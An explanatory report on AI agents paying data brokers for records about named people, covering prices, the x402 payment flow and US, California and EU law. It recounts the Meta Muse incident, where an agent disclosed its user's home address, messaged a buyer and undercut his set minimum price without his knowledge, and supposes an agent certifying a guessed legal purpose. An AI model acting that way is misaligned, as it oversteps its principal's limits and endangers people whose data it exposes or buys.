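# Limits on AI agents buying personal data from data brokers

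## How an AI agent buys a record about a person

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, software interfaces or a payment wallet. A data broker is a business that sells personal data about people with whom it has no direct relationship. In 2026 an agent with a funded wallet can buy a record of a named person's home address, phone numbers and relatives for less than fifty cents, without opening an account with the seller. Sellers intend these records mostly for sales teams, but nothing in the transaction prevents others from buying them. Somebody therefore has to decide which of these purchases an agent may make and how to enforce that decision.

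The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, such as a sales manager who wants a list of leads. The data subject is the person the record is about, who is usually neither the buyer nor the seller and, outside a handful of US states, has little chance of finding out about the sale.

### What brokers sell

Legal definitions of a broker vary, but the trade itself is easy to describe. Sherman (2021), in *Data Brokers and Sensitive Data on U.S. Individuals*, uses "data brokerage" broadly, for buying, aggregating, selling and licensing data, so a firm that only resells another broker's records is in the business too. The main products differ a good deal in what they contain:

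- A people-search service sells the addresses, phone numbers and relatives of named individuals. Whitepages is a long-established American one. In its entry on the website of the California Attorney General, the company lists fraud prevention, family safety and background vetting among the uses of its data.
- Business contact data covers a person's working life: job title, employer, work email, career history. Buyers often want it for enrichment, which means adding bought details to a record they already have, such as a job history to an email address.
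- Marketing profiles sort people by what they might buy or respond to, and much of the content is guesswork. The Markup's *From heavy purchasers of pregnancy tests to the depression prone* (2023), by a US newsroom that investigates technology, analysed 650,000 such labels from Xandr, Microsoft's advertising platform.
- Location data shows where a phone has been. California's privacy regulator, in CalPrivacy's *California Data Broker Registry*, names precise geolocation among the things brokers may collect and sell. Cuebiq, one company in this line, processed 26 million deletion requests in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*.
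- Consumer reports, such as credit reports and many background checks, help lenders, insurers and employers decide about a person. US law lets someone obtain one only for a listed reason, known as a permissible purpose.

### What one broker's files contain

Files that consumers requested from data brokers give an unusually detailed view of what a broker holds. Consumer Reports, a US non-profit, encouraged volunteers to request their data from large brokers under new state privacy laws, and shared the results with reporters. More than 100 files had come back by September 2026. The Markup's *Who’s buying your personal data* (2026) focuses on Acxiom, an Arkansas broker, partly because it is large and partly because it sent detailed answers.

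Tracey Reed, who works for a non-profit in Oregon, received 58 pages. They covered her supposed income, employment, education, online shopping and charitable giving, and gave her home's latitude and longitude. Across the files the reporters read, Acxiom made predictions in more than 3,000 categories. Many were scores out of 100 for ordinary shopping, such as how likely someone was to spend money at Nike or to be looking to buy a Tesla Cybertruck. Others covered alcohol use, body mass index, food insecurity, the ability to pay medical expenses and the likelihood of getting a mammogram.

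The companion piece, The Markup's *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here’s what’s in them* (2026), adds the identifiers that link this data to one person: a phone's advertising ID, a smart TV's tracking identifier, a home's IP address and a car's identification number. Brokers' clients use them to follow a person across devices. Acxiom says it covers roughly 95% of US adults, so an American whom an agent looks up by name very likely has a file with at least one broker.

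A large part of that file may be false. Reed found much of hers incorrect, and one volunteer's report held six different guesses at the same person's age. A retailer that mails a catalogue based on a bad guess loses the postage. An agent gathering facts about one person can get more wrong, because the same response can contain both modelled estimates and public records.

The privacy experts The Markup interviewed thought the list of buyers was the most revealing part. It includes more than 100 companies, among them GEICO, State Farm, Citi, JPMorgan Chase and General Motors. Reporters could see those names because laws in states such as Minnesota and Oregon require companies to disclose who bought a consumer's data. The files came from volunteers and from Acxiom, which answered more fully than other brokers did, so the 3,000 categories describe Acxiom and not the whole industry.

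### One purchase, step by step

The newer way to buy a record uses x402, a payment protocol in which a web service quotes a price and the agent pays for each request from its wallet. The name comes from HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", which was almost unused for decades. The x402 Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now manages the standard, according to the Stellar Development Foundation, a member of the x402 Foundation.

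Suppose a principal asks an agent for the current address of a former colleague, and the agent has found a people-search service that takes x402. The purchase then goes like this:

1. The agent sends a web request containing whatever it knows, perhaps a name and a city.
2. The service answers with code 402 and a price, say $0.22.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment for that amount in USDC, a digital token designed to hold the value of one US dollar, and the agent repeats the request with the payment attached.
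4. The service verifies the payment and returns the record.

The whole exchange takes seconds. AgentCash, a widely listed agent wallet, completes a payment only if the request succeeds, according to skills.sh's *agentcash wallet*. A person has to install the wallet and put money into it. After that, the software pays automatically, and no later step needs anyone's approval unless the principal has arranged for it.

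### What goes when the account goes

In an ordinary data sale, the buyer first opens an account. The seller then issues an API key, a secret string sent with each request to identify the customer. Fachler, writing for the Stellar Development Foundation, says an agent's autonomy usually ends at this point because a human has to enter billing details or set up a subscription in advance. With x402, any agent with a funded wallet can pay any participating service without an earlier relationship, according to *Pay for services with x402*, from the documentation for Base, a blockchain that carries many of these payments.

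Brokers' own terms illustrate the older procedure. People Data Labs, which sells professional profiles, requires even pay-per-use customers to have an account and an issued key, according to xpay, a vendor that scores services on how easily agents can buy from them. Whitepages asks potential customers to submit their contact details for a custom quote and promises a reply within one to three business days, according to a mirrored copy of its *The Industry’s Trusted People Search and Property Data API*. TransUnion's *TLO Subscriber Agreement Additional Terms and Conditions* grants the subscriber a restricted, revocable licence that the subscriber may not transfer or sublicense.

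In April 2026, Merit Systems, a New York company that makes AgentCash and other payment tools for agents, announced a partnership with Minerva, a consumer database with more than 250 million profiles. Merit Systems' *AgentCash x Minerva* (2026) describes how access used to require sales calls, legal review, weeks of onboarding and a six-figure annual bill. The company presents the removal of these steps as the selling point, writing that an agent now pays a few cents and gets a profile with "no human in the loop".

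x402 removes steps that could protect privacy along with merely tedious ones, such as filling in a billing form. An account gives the seller a name, a contract that the named customer has accepted, and the option of closing the account if the customer turns out to have lied. During legal review, a person on the buyer's side asked whether the company should have the data at all. Spending caps and marketplace screening can restore some of these checks, but the basic exchange of price and payment requires neither.

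The seller keeps only the buyer's wallet address. Merit Systems' *Introducing router* (2026) recommends using the wallet's signature to recognise a returning buyer, and the company also runs a public index of x402 transactions and the wallets behind them. A seller could therefore refuse a wallet it distrusts. The buyer could then switch to another, because AgentCash creates a wallet automatically on first use, according to the *Documentation* for StableEnrich, Merit's storefront for this kind of data. If Acxiom had sold its profiles this way and kept no other records, Tracey Reed's list of buyers would have been a list of wallet addresses.

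Low prices for records about people predate x402. EnformionGO's *No Minimums, Contracts, or Hidden Fees* offers them to high-volume customers from $0.01 a match. x402 makes similar prices available to a stranger who buys a single record and never returns. For example, People Data Labs' *Pricing Details* offers 100 free records to anyone who signs up, but its cheapest paid monthly plan charges $0.28 a match with a $98 minimum. Merit sells matches from People Data Labs at the same $0.28 each, with no minimum or sign-up.

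### The listings and what $100 buys

Merit publishes its offers as "skills", short instruction files that an agent loads to learn what a tool does and when to use it. Prices and suppliers have changed between versions. An early version, Merit Systems' *data-enrichment*, listed person enrichment at $0.0495, with data from the sales-information company Apollo. The later version, *data-enrichment* on Tessl, a registry where developers find skills, lists People Data Labs and Minerva instead of Apollo. Both versions list "contact recovery", a search for someone's missing email address or phone number, at $0.20.

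Merit Systems' *people-property* advertised a Whitepages person search for $0.44 that would return an age range, current and past addresses, phone numbers, relatives and associates. Tessl's later *people-property* lists the search at $0.22, and the record can also include an exact date of birth, email addresses, properties owned and an employer.

| Product and supplier | Price | What the buyer gets | Purchases for $100 |
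|---|---|---|---|
| Person enrichment, Apollo (earlier listing) | $0.0495 | Employer, job history, location, social profiles, phone numbers | 2,020 |
| Person enrichment, Minerva | $0.05 | Demographics, income and wealth estimates, work history, emails, phone numbers | 2,000 |
| Contact recovery, Clado | $0.20 | Missing email addresses and phone numbers | 500 |
| Person search, Whitepages (later listing) | $0.22 | Date of birth, addresses, phone numbers, emails, relatives, property | 454 |
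| Person enrichment, People Data Labs | $0.28 per match | Full professional profile | 357 |
| Person search, Whitepages (earlier listing) | $0.44 | Age range, addresses, phone numbers, relatives and associates | 227 |

An agent would pay $0.27 per person for both a Minerva profile and a Whitepages record at the later prices, so its $100 would cover 370 people. These offers span three of the five broker products: people-search records, business contact data and marketing profiles, which Minerva offers as income and wealth estimates. Merit's people-search and enrichment listings include neither location histories nor consumer reports.

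Both versions of the Whitepages listing carry a warning to use the data "only for legitimate purposes", and some of the suggested workflows begin by confirming that such a purpose exists. However, the documented request has no field for stating one, so any check happens inside the agent and the seller learns nothing from it. Merit also advises agents to try free sources first and pay only for essential lookups, but it presents this as a way to save money, which is a weaker reason at $0.22 than it was at $0.44.

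It is unclear whether Whitepages has agreed to this resale. Merit's listings name Whitepages as the source but don't mention a licence, whereas Merit announced its arrangement with Minerva as a partnership. Whitepages' sales page doesn't mention resale, and it describes support for AI pipelines and agent tool connections as "coming soon". Merit and Whitepages may well have an unannounced agreement. Merit presumably holds an ordinary customer account with Whitepages or an intermediary. If so, the supplier's customer is Merit rather than the agent's principal, and the supplier may know Merit's name but not the principal's.

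The business is still small. Merit reported in July 2026 that its 44 paid services had earned about $40,000 from some 765,000 transactions since the start of the year, an average of roughly five cents each. That total includes web search and other tools unrelated to named people, and Merit gives no separate figure for personal data. Nobody has shown that agents are already buying records in bulk, so the case for limits rests on what an agent can now do for a few cents. Alby also advertises pay-per-query access to more than 800 million professional profiles, payable directly from a wallet, with contractual restrictions on consumer marketing.

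Ordinary consumers can now use AI agents that spend money. Merit Systems makes two of them. Its desktop agent, Poncho, "buys what it needs to finish" when someone requests a report or a list of sales leads, according to the company's *Developer Resources*. Its messaging assistant, OpenInstinct, asks before it spends.

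## What the law requires of people who buy and sell personal data

No general US federal law requires people to have a good reason for buying a record about someone else. Congress has instead regulated particular kinds of records, beginning with credit files, so a buyer's duties depend on what the record contains and what the buyer wants it for. Most newer laws place their duties on sellers. When an agent pays $0.22 for a Whitepages search, its principal can usually obtain the result lawfully, but a few purposes make the purchase unlawful.

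### Consumer reports and permissible purposes

The strictest duties on buyers come from the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which Congress passed in 1970. By then, credit bureaus held files on more than 110 million people, and a stranger could get one fairly easily. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes most of the rules under the Act, describes one test in *Protecting Americans from Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2024). A reporter used the name of a fictitious company, pretended that it wanted to offer credit, requested 20 reports at random from 20 agencies and received ten. Those agencies had a company name they could look up, whereas a seller that takes x402 payments may have only a wallet address.

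The Act gave consumers the right to see their files and dispute errors, and it required consumer reporting agencies to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy. It also banned anyone from supplying or obtaining a consumer report except for a permissible purpose. This ban matters most for AI agents because it applies to buyers as well as sellers.

The definition of a consumer report covers the content of almost any profile, since it includes a person's character, general reputation and "mode of living" as well as creditworthiness. But the information must also come from a consumer reporting agency, a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers in order to supply such reports to others. And it must be used, expected to be used or collected to help decide whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or something else on the Act's list. Most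 people-search services rely on this last condition to stay outside the Act.

Section 604 sets out the permissible purposes. The main ones are:

- a decision about credit, or the review of an existing account
- an employment decision, with the person's written permission
- underwriting insurance
- a decision about a licence or government benefit, where the law requires officials to consider the applicant's finances
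- a legitimate business need in a transaction that the consumer started, such as a rental application
- a court order, or the consumer's own written instructions

Finding a former colleague isn't on the list, and neither is preparing for a sales call.

Section 607 also requires the agency to make prospective users identify themselves, certify their purposes and certify that they will use the report for nothing else. Before supplying a report to a new customer, the agency must make a reasonable effort to verify the customer's identity and stated use. The certification can be general, so a lender can certify once when it opens an account and then order reports for years. An AI agent ordering through that account relies on the earlier certification, which a person may have made without expecting software to choose which reports to order.

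Anyone who knowingly and wilfully obtains a consumer's information from a consumer reporting agency under false pretences commits a crime and faces a fine and up to two years in prison. An individual who does this, or who knowingly obtains a report without a permissible purpose, can also owe the consumer actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater.

An employer that uses an agent to screen job applicants must tell each applicant in a separate document that it plans to order a report, and get written authorisation, before the agent orders it. Before the employer rejects someone because of the report, it must provide a copy and a summary of the applicant's rights. The agent could send these documents itself, but it can't buy the report until the applicant gives permission. An agent can buy someone's address from a people-search service without first giving that person a chance to refuse.

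### Driving records and bank records

Two other federal laws restrict buyers according to where the data came from. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 covers personal information in state motor vehicle records, such as the name and address linked to a number plate. In 1989, a stalker killed the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private investigator got her address from California's records. The law lists 14 permitted uses, including court proceedings and insurance investigations. Anyone who knowingly obtains the data for another use can owe the driver at least $2,500. Making a false representation to get the data is unlawful in itself.

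Resellers of driving records must also keep a list of who received the data and for which permitted purpose, and retain it for five years. A seller that knows only a buyer's wallet address could not keep that list. An x402 service could still sell driving records if it added an identity check and a field for the purpose, but this would bring back part of the account setup that the protocol lets buyers skip.

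The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 bans pretexting for financial records, which means getting a bank customer's information by lying to the bank or the customer. The ban also covers anyone who asks another person to get the information, knowing that the other person will lie, so buying from a broker doesn't protect a client who knows that the broker gets information this way.

This ban covers only financial institutions' customer information. In 1999 Liam Youens paid Docusearch, an online information broker, to find out where Amy Boyer worked. A subcontractor got the answer by calling Boyer under a pretext, and Youens went to her workplace and killed her. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), New Hampshire's Supreme Court held that an investigator who sells a person's information to a client owes that person reasonable care, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable. The decision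 binds only New Hampshire's courts and concerns the seller's duty, not the buyer's. Still, a broker that sold workplace addresses to any buyer with a funded wallet would have difficulty showing that it had taken much care.

### Why most people-search sales fall outside the FCRA

People-search services commonly state in their terms that they are not consumer reporting agencies, and they forbid customers to use the results to screen employees, tenants or borrowers. If a service really doesn't collect or sell its data for those decisions, and doesn't expect customers to use it that way, its records generally aren't consumer reports, so the buyer doesn't need a permissible purpose or have to certify anything.

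The disclaimer doesn't protect a business whose conduct contradicts it. In 2012 the people-search company Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. According to the FTC, Spokeo had marketed its profiles to recruiters and human resources departments. The company added a disclaimer in 2010, but the FTC alleged that it failed to make sure existing customers stopped using the profiles for hiring. In 2023 two more people-search companies, TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate, which also had disclaimers, agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle charges that included FCRA violations.

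Whether the FCRA applies also depends on how the buyer uses the data. A principal who wants an old friend's address can buy a people-search record without triggering the FCRA. A landlord who buys the same record to screen a tenant breaks the service's terms and may violate the Act. An agent would send the same request in both cases, so only the agent and its principal would know the purpose. An agent warned to use the data "only for legitimate purposes", as on Merit's Whitepages listings, would still have to work out for itself that a special law covers tenant screening.

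### The rule that the consumer bureau withdrew

In December 2024 the CFPB proposed a rule that would have brought much more of this trade under the FCRA. The CFPB argued that brokers were selling sensitive data in the belief that the Act didn't apply to them, and that stalkers and scammers were among those who benefited. Several of the proposed changes would have affected purchases that an agent can now make for cents:

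- **Income and credit data.** A broker that sold information about someone's credit history, credit score, debt payments or "income or financial tier" would generally have been a consumer reporting agency, whatever the buyer's purpose. Minerva's $0.05 profiles include income estimates, so they would probably have counted as consumer reports.
- **Names and addresses.** Identifying details such as a name, address or age would have counted as a consumer report when a consumer reporting agency had collected them to prepare one. The industry calls this "credit header" data, and brokers use it to locate people.
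- **Actual use.** Information from a consumer reporting agency would have counted if someone used it for a covered decision, even without evidence that the agency knew or expected this.
- **Marketing.** The "legitimate business need" purpose would not have covered marketing. A sales team's agent could not have relied on it to buy leads.

A consumer could still have authorised a report for any reason, but only by signing a separate form that stated it. The CFPB also said the rule would not interfere with fraud prevention or identity checks connected with a permissible purpose, such as a credit application.

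I think the proposal's weakness was that it made useful searches difficult when they involved no such transaction. For example, if a charity tracing a missing relative needed an address that came from credit header data, it would have had to have another permissible purpose or written instructions from the person it was trying to find.

The CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew the proposal in May 2025. It said that a rule was not necessary or appropriate at that time and that the proposal didn't match its current reading of the Act. An agent's purchases therefore still fall under the older, less certain test, which depends heavily on why the seller collected the data and how it expects customers to use it.

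### What California requires of sellers

California regulates brokers through the Delete Act of 2023, which the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) enforces. Instead of asking why a buyer wants a record, the Act gives Californians a way to remove the record from sale. The process works as follows:

1. **Registration.** A business that acted as a data broker in the previous year must register by January 31, pay a fee and disclose what kinds of data it collected and whether it sold to certain kinds of customer.
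2. **A single request.** A Californian uses the free Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened in January 2026, to send one request to more than 600 brokers. DROP immediately hashes the person's details, which means that it turns them into scrambled codes. As CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains, brokers never receive the raw details.
3. **Matching.** Since August 1, 2026, each broker has had to visit DROP at least once every 45 days and download the lists it has selected. There are six, including one of email addresses and one that combines name, date of birth and ZIP code, according to CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests*. The broker puts its own records into the same format, hashes them and looks for matching codes.
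4. **Deletion.** When the broker finds a match, it must delete all the non-exempt data it holds on that person and direct its service providers to do the same. If the details match several people, the broker may keep the data but must stop selling it.
5. **Repetition.** The broker has to keep deleting if it acquires the person's data again, and it generally may not sell the new data either.

A deletion request can fail at the matching step. Old and current email addresses produce different hashes, so a broker that holds only the old address will report "record not found" and keep the file. People can improve their chances of a match by adding a phone's advertising ID, a television's ID or a vehicle identification number, but many people don't know these identifiers.

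The exemptions matter more for people-search records. California's privacy law does not count lawfully available government records, or some information that people have made public themselves, as personal information. It also exempts data to the extent that the FCRA or certain other federal privacy laws regulate it. An agent could still buy a home address that a seller took from a public property record, even after the person who lives there had used DROP.

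At a board meeting on August 7, 2026, CalPrivacy reported that Californians had submitted 450,000 requests and that 30% of registered brokers had begun processing them in the first week, according to White's *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike*. Brokers that hadn't started by then could still have met their first deadline in mid-September, because the cycle is 45 days. By August 25, more than 500,000 people had registered, according to MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026). That is a little over 1% of the state's population, and it counts sign-ups rather than files deleted by brokers.

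#### Fines and the LocateSmarter case

A broker that fails to process deletions faces a fine of $200 per request per day, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. A broker that ignored 500,000 requests for one day would in theory owe $100 million. Failing to register costs $200 a day in total, which a large company could treat as a minor expense. In August 2026 CalPrivacy (2026) announced a fine of $52,400, equal to 262 days at that rate, for Cybba, a Boston advertising broker that had missed the 2025 deadline.

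Two days earlier, CalPrivacy (2026) had announced a decision requiring LocateSmarter, an Iowa broker, to pay $116,490 and change its practices. The agency had already brought more than a dozen cases against brokers, but this was its first decision against one under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's general privacy law, and its first under both that law and the Delete Act. The total included $110,490 in fines, of which only $30,600 came under the Delete Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Privacy Protection Agency imposed fines of USD 110'490 on LocateSmarter* (2026).

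LocateSmarter registered late. It also required people to give the last four digits of their Social Security numbers before they could opt out of sales. CalPrivacy treated this requirement as a breach of data minimisation, the duty to collect no more data than a task needs. Only a few people had tried to opt out. LocateSmarter's files held full Social Security numbers, driver's licence information and inferences such as whether a person was "litigious".

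CalPrivacy treated LocateSmarter as a broker even though it got some of its data through licensing agreements, so a storefront that resells another company's records to agents can't assume that only its supplier has to register. Some small storefronts may be exempt, because the Delete Act covers only a "business" as the CCPA defines one. A company generally qualifies if its annual revenue exceeds about $26.6 million, if it buys, sells or shares the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. A small storefront that sells mainly personal records would still qualify under the last test.

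#### Who bought the data

Brokers must disclose in the registry whether, in the past year, they sold or shared data with developers of generative AI, federal or state governments, law enforcement, or "foreign actors", meaning China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. An entry must be true and correct, and CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that an honest mistake still counts as a violation. The fine is $200 for each day the wrong information stays in the registry.

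One example in the advisory is a start-up that is designing a chatbot and buys consumer data for a tool it is developing. The question is whether the broker must disclose the start-up as a generative AI developer. But if a sales manager's agent buys a phone number, the customer is the manager, who doesn't become a developer by using a chatbot. The registry could therefore show a broker's sales to AI companies and omit all its sales to those companies' users, even when an agent made every purchase.

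A broker that takes payment from unnamed wallets also can't be sure whether any of its buyers was a foreign actor, yet it must answer that question correctly on its registration form.

#### Changes from 2027

California tightened these rules in September 2026. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains that AB 883 shortens the DROP cycle from 45 days to 30. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 883 (Lowenthal)* (2026) lists it as a non-urgency bill, so under the state's usual rule the shorter cycle should begin on January 1, 2027. Brokers must undergo independent audits every three years starting in 2028. White reports that the annual fee rises from $6,000 to $9,500 in 2027.

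Much of AB 883 concerns the safety of public officials. The man indicted for killings at the homes of Minnesota politicians allegedly had a list of more than 45 officials' addresses from people-search websites, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 883 (Lowenthal)* (2026). From July 2027, state and local bodies must tell elected officials and judges that they can use the DROP deletion system. Government lawyers will be able to sue brokers on behalf of these officials and judges, and a court may award punitive damages for wilful violations, according to the bill's text in GovBuddy's *AB 883* (2026). Other Californians can also use DROP, but the bill doesn't extend these lawsuits to them.

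Another new law, SB 923, applies to businesses that buy personal data. The CCPA currently requires a business to delete on request only the data it collected from the consumer, so a company that added bought data to its customer list could keep the bought data. From January 1, 2027, it will have to delete that data too, subject to exemptions. It will be allowed to keep a suppression list so that it doesn't add the same person's details again the next time it buys data. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) notes that Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and New Jersey already have this stronger standard.

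A business covered by the CCPA needs to know which records its agents bought and where they stored them, or it can't delete them all. SB 923 doesn't restrict the purchase. A private individual who sends an agent to look up a neighbour has no deletion duty under the CCPA.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have restricted sales of geolocation, biometric and other sensitive information, calling the proposed categorical ban "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

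### Sales to foreign adversaries

Federal law prohibits some sales because of who the buyer is. Under the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024, a data broker may not supply Americans' sensitive personal data to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to an entity that one of them controls. Controlled entities include companies based in those countries and companies at least 20% owned by their residents. Sensitive data includes government identifiers, health information and precise location. The law sets no minimum volume, so supplying a single record can violate it. The FTC enforces the law and sent warning letters to 13 data brokers in February 2026.

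A separate Justice Department rule, in effect since April 2025, bans data brokerage that gives "countries of concern", or people and companies tied to them, access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk. Its list of countries adds Cuba and Venezuela to the other four. Data counts as bulk if it passes a threshold within 12 months, such as precise locations from more than 1,000 devices, or health or financial data on more than 10,000 people. Names, addresses and phone numbers linked only to one another don't count towards the thresholds, so an ordinary people-search record may fall outside them.

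The rule also covers bulk sales to other foreign buyers. The seller must get a contractual promise that the buyer won't pass the data on to a country of concern, and must report known or suspected violations. A bare x402 exchange includes no such promise, so it is hard to see how a seller could comply through one alone. The volume thresholds are also hard to apply because they add up sales to the same buyer, and a buyer who spreads purchases over 50 wallets may look like 50 small customers.

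Congress has considered broader limits on brokers. The federal DELETE Act, first introduced in 2022, would have created a national deletion system. The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 would have set up a national broker registry. Neither bill reached a floor vote before its Congress ended. Washington currently leans towards less regulation of AI. According to WilmerHale, leading AI executives met President Trump in September 2026 to endorse a federal approach based on industry self-regulation.

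### A buyer's duties under European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to have a lawful basis for processing any personal data, and buying a record counts as processing. The GDPR covers organisations established in the EU and can also cover those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It exempts an individual's purely personal activities, so it would usually not apply to a private person looking for an old friend.

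A recruitment firm in Paris whose agent buys job histories needs a lawful basis for doing so. It could use consent, but it has had no contact with the candidates, so it would more likely rely on "legitimate interests". The firm must then have a real interest, need the purchase to pursue it, and judge that the candidates' interests and rights don't outweigh it. It must also specify its purpose when it collects the data. If it later wants to use the job histories to sell training courses, it must show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one or find another legal ground. An American buyer of the same histories would usually have no such duty under federal law.

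The firm must then notify the candidates, because Article 14 of the GDPR applies to anyone who obtains personal data from a source other than the person concerned. The notice must identify the buyer, its purposes and the source of the data, and the firm must send it within a month, or at first contact if that comes sooner. A firm subject to the GDPR that spent $100 on Minerva and Whitepages records for 370 people would in principle have to send 370 notices, and writing them could easily cost more than the data.

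The law makes an exception where giving notice would take disproportionate effort, but regulators don't accept it readily. In 2019 Poland's data protection authority fined the business information company Bisnode about €220,000 for failing to notify millions of people whose details it had taken from public registers. Bisnode had emailed the people whose addresses it had and put a notice on its website for the rest, because letters would have been expensive. Of the roughly 90,000 people who received a notice, more than 12,000 objected to the processing. This suggests how many people might object to a purchase if they heard about it, though these people were listed in business registers, and private individuals might respond differently.

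### When software makes the purchase

Under the US Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000, a contract doesn't lose its legal effect merely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. The Act's definition of an electronic agent covers a program that acts without anyone reviewing the action at the time, which fairly describes an x402 purchase. The absence of a human at the moment of sale therefore doesn't by itself undo the contract, though the parties may dispute whose act it was.

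A certification under the FCRA raises a harder question because it is a statement of what the buyer intends. For example, a property manager who is curious about a neighbour might tell an agent to "find out about" them. The agent might wrongly conclude that the neighbour has applied for a flat, certify tenant screening as the purpose and order a report. A prosecutor might struggle to prove the false-pretences offence, which requires someone to act knowingly and wilfully, because the manager never saw the false certification and the agent made a reasonable guess. The manager could still face a civil claim under the ban on obtaining a report without a permissible purpose, which applies even if nobody lied.

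California's SB 1106 defined agentic AI as systems that pursue multistep goals and can act in the world, including by "making purchases", according to the July 2026 text in GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026). The bill used that definition only to add such systems to a state risk analysis and to an inventory of the AI that state agencies use. It would have placed no new duty on brokers that sell to agents or on people who use agents to buy. An Assembly committee held the bill back on August 13, 2026.

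## What an instruction and a budget authorise

The laws on personal data mostly settle what a principal may buy. They don't settle whether the principal has asked for a particular purchase. An agent has authority for an act when its principal has agreed, expressly or by implication, that the agent should do it on the principal's behalf. A funded wallet makes it easy to confuse this with two other things, so it helps to separate all three:

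- **Being able to pay.** The wallet holds enough money and the seller accepts it.
- **Being told to pay.** The principal has asked for the purchase, or for something that plainly includes it.
- **Being entitled to the data.** The law, the seller's terms and any duties to the data subject allow this buyer to have this record for this purpose.

A sales manager's agent with $100 and an instruction to draft an email can pay for the recipient's home address, but nobody told it to. A landlord can tell an agent to buy a people-search record for tenant screening even though the landlord isn't entitled to use the record that way. A lender may be entitled to an applicant's credit report, but an agent told only to check the application for missing pages has no instruction to buy it.

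### The Muse address incident

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, reported for the Associated Press that Muse accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup and gave out Robb's home address, all without his knowledge. When the buyer arrived late at night, within a day of Muse taking over the sale, it sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, again without his knowledge.

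According to *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026), it was unclear at first whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Robb later learned that he had chosen "always allow" when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had assumed that the agent would still check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address.

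Most of what Muse did served the task. A seller who agrees to a pickup has to tell the buyer where to come, so a rule allowing whatever the sale requires would have allowed Muse to share the address. A human assistant would also have shared it, but would then have told Robb that someone was coming. Robb had given Muse access to the address, and Muse treated that access as permission to use the address in a deal he hadn't seen.

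Muse also broke an explicit limit when it suggested to a buyer of another item that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the error. Clearer instructions would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

In the incident, an agent gave out its principal's own data. An agent that buys from a broker obtains someone else's, which makes mistakes harder to notice. Robb found out because a stranger came to his house, and he could then disconnect Muse from his apps. A person whose address an agent buys usually gets no notice and has no settings to change.

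### The argument from a lawful purchase and a budget

An agent deciding whether to buy a record could reason, "My principal may lawfully buy this and gave me a budget, so I may buy it." This is a reconstruction, and none of the developers discussed below has adopted it. Set out in full, it needs four premises:

1. My principal may lawfully buy this record.
2. Whatever my principal may lawfully buy, I may buy on my principal's behalf.
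3. By giving me a task and a budget, my principal agreed to this purchase.
4. If my principal has agreed to a lawful purchase, nobody else's agreement is needed.

#### Whether the principal may lawfully buy the record

Whether a purchase is lawful often depends on its purpose, which the agent may not know. "Find out where Dana Ruiz lives" could come from an old friend, a landlord or a stalker. The agent can reasonably assume an innocent purpose for many requests, since most people who say they are looking for an old friend are telling the truth. This assumption about the principal becomes less reasonable as the record becomes more sensitive or the instruction more vague.

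#### Whether an agent may buy whatever its principal may buy

People often delegate purchases, and delegating a data purchase isn't wrong in itself. It becomes difficult when the seller requires a statement as well as a payment, such as the certification required for a consumer report. An agent can pass on a purpose that its principal has stated, but it can't truthfully certify one that it has guessed. It also can't promise how the principal will use the report later unless the principal has made that promise.

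A principal could solve much of this by stating the purpose in advance. The agent would then copy the statement into the seller's form and stop if it didn't fit. If the statement turned out to be false, the principal would be the one who had lied. Without a stated purpose, an agent that needs the report to finish its task has a reason to pick whichever purpose will get it the report.

#### Whether a budget implies consent

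The third premise is the weakest. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, a human agent has actual authority to do something when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. This authority covers acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. A budget implies consent to some unplanned purchases, since a principal who had foreseen every purchase could have listed them.

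A budget mainly limits how much an agent can spend. It used to limit the kind of purchase too, because unusual things tended to be expensive. An assistant with $5 for expenses could buy a coffee but couldn't hire a private investigator. At $0.22 a search, an agent with the same $5 can look up the home addresses and relatives of 22 people without asking for more money.

Suppose a principal is about to meet a possible business partner and tells an agent to "find out what you can about her" for up to $5. The agent buys her Whitepages record, which can include her date of birth, home address and relatives. The principal may have wanted only her career history, but the instruction was broad, the purchase was cheap and probably lawful, and having to approve every lookup would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

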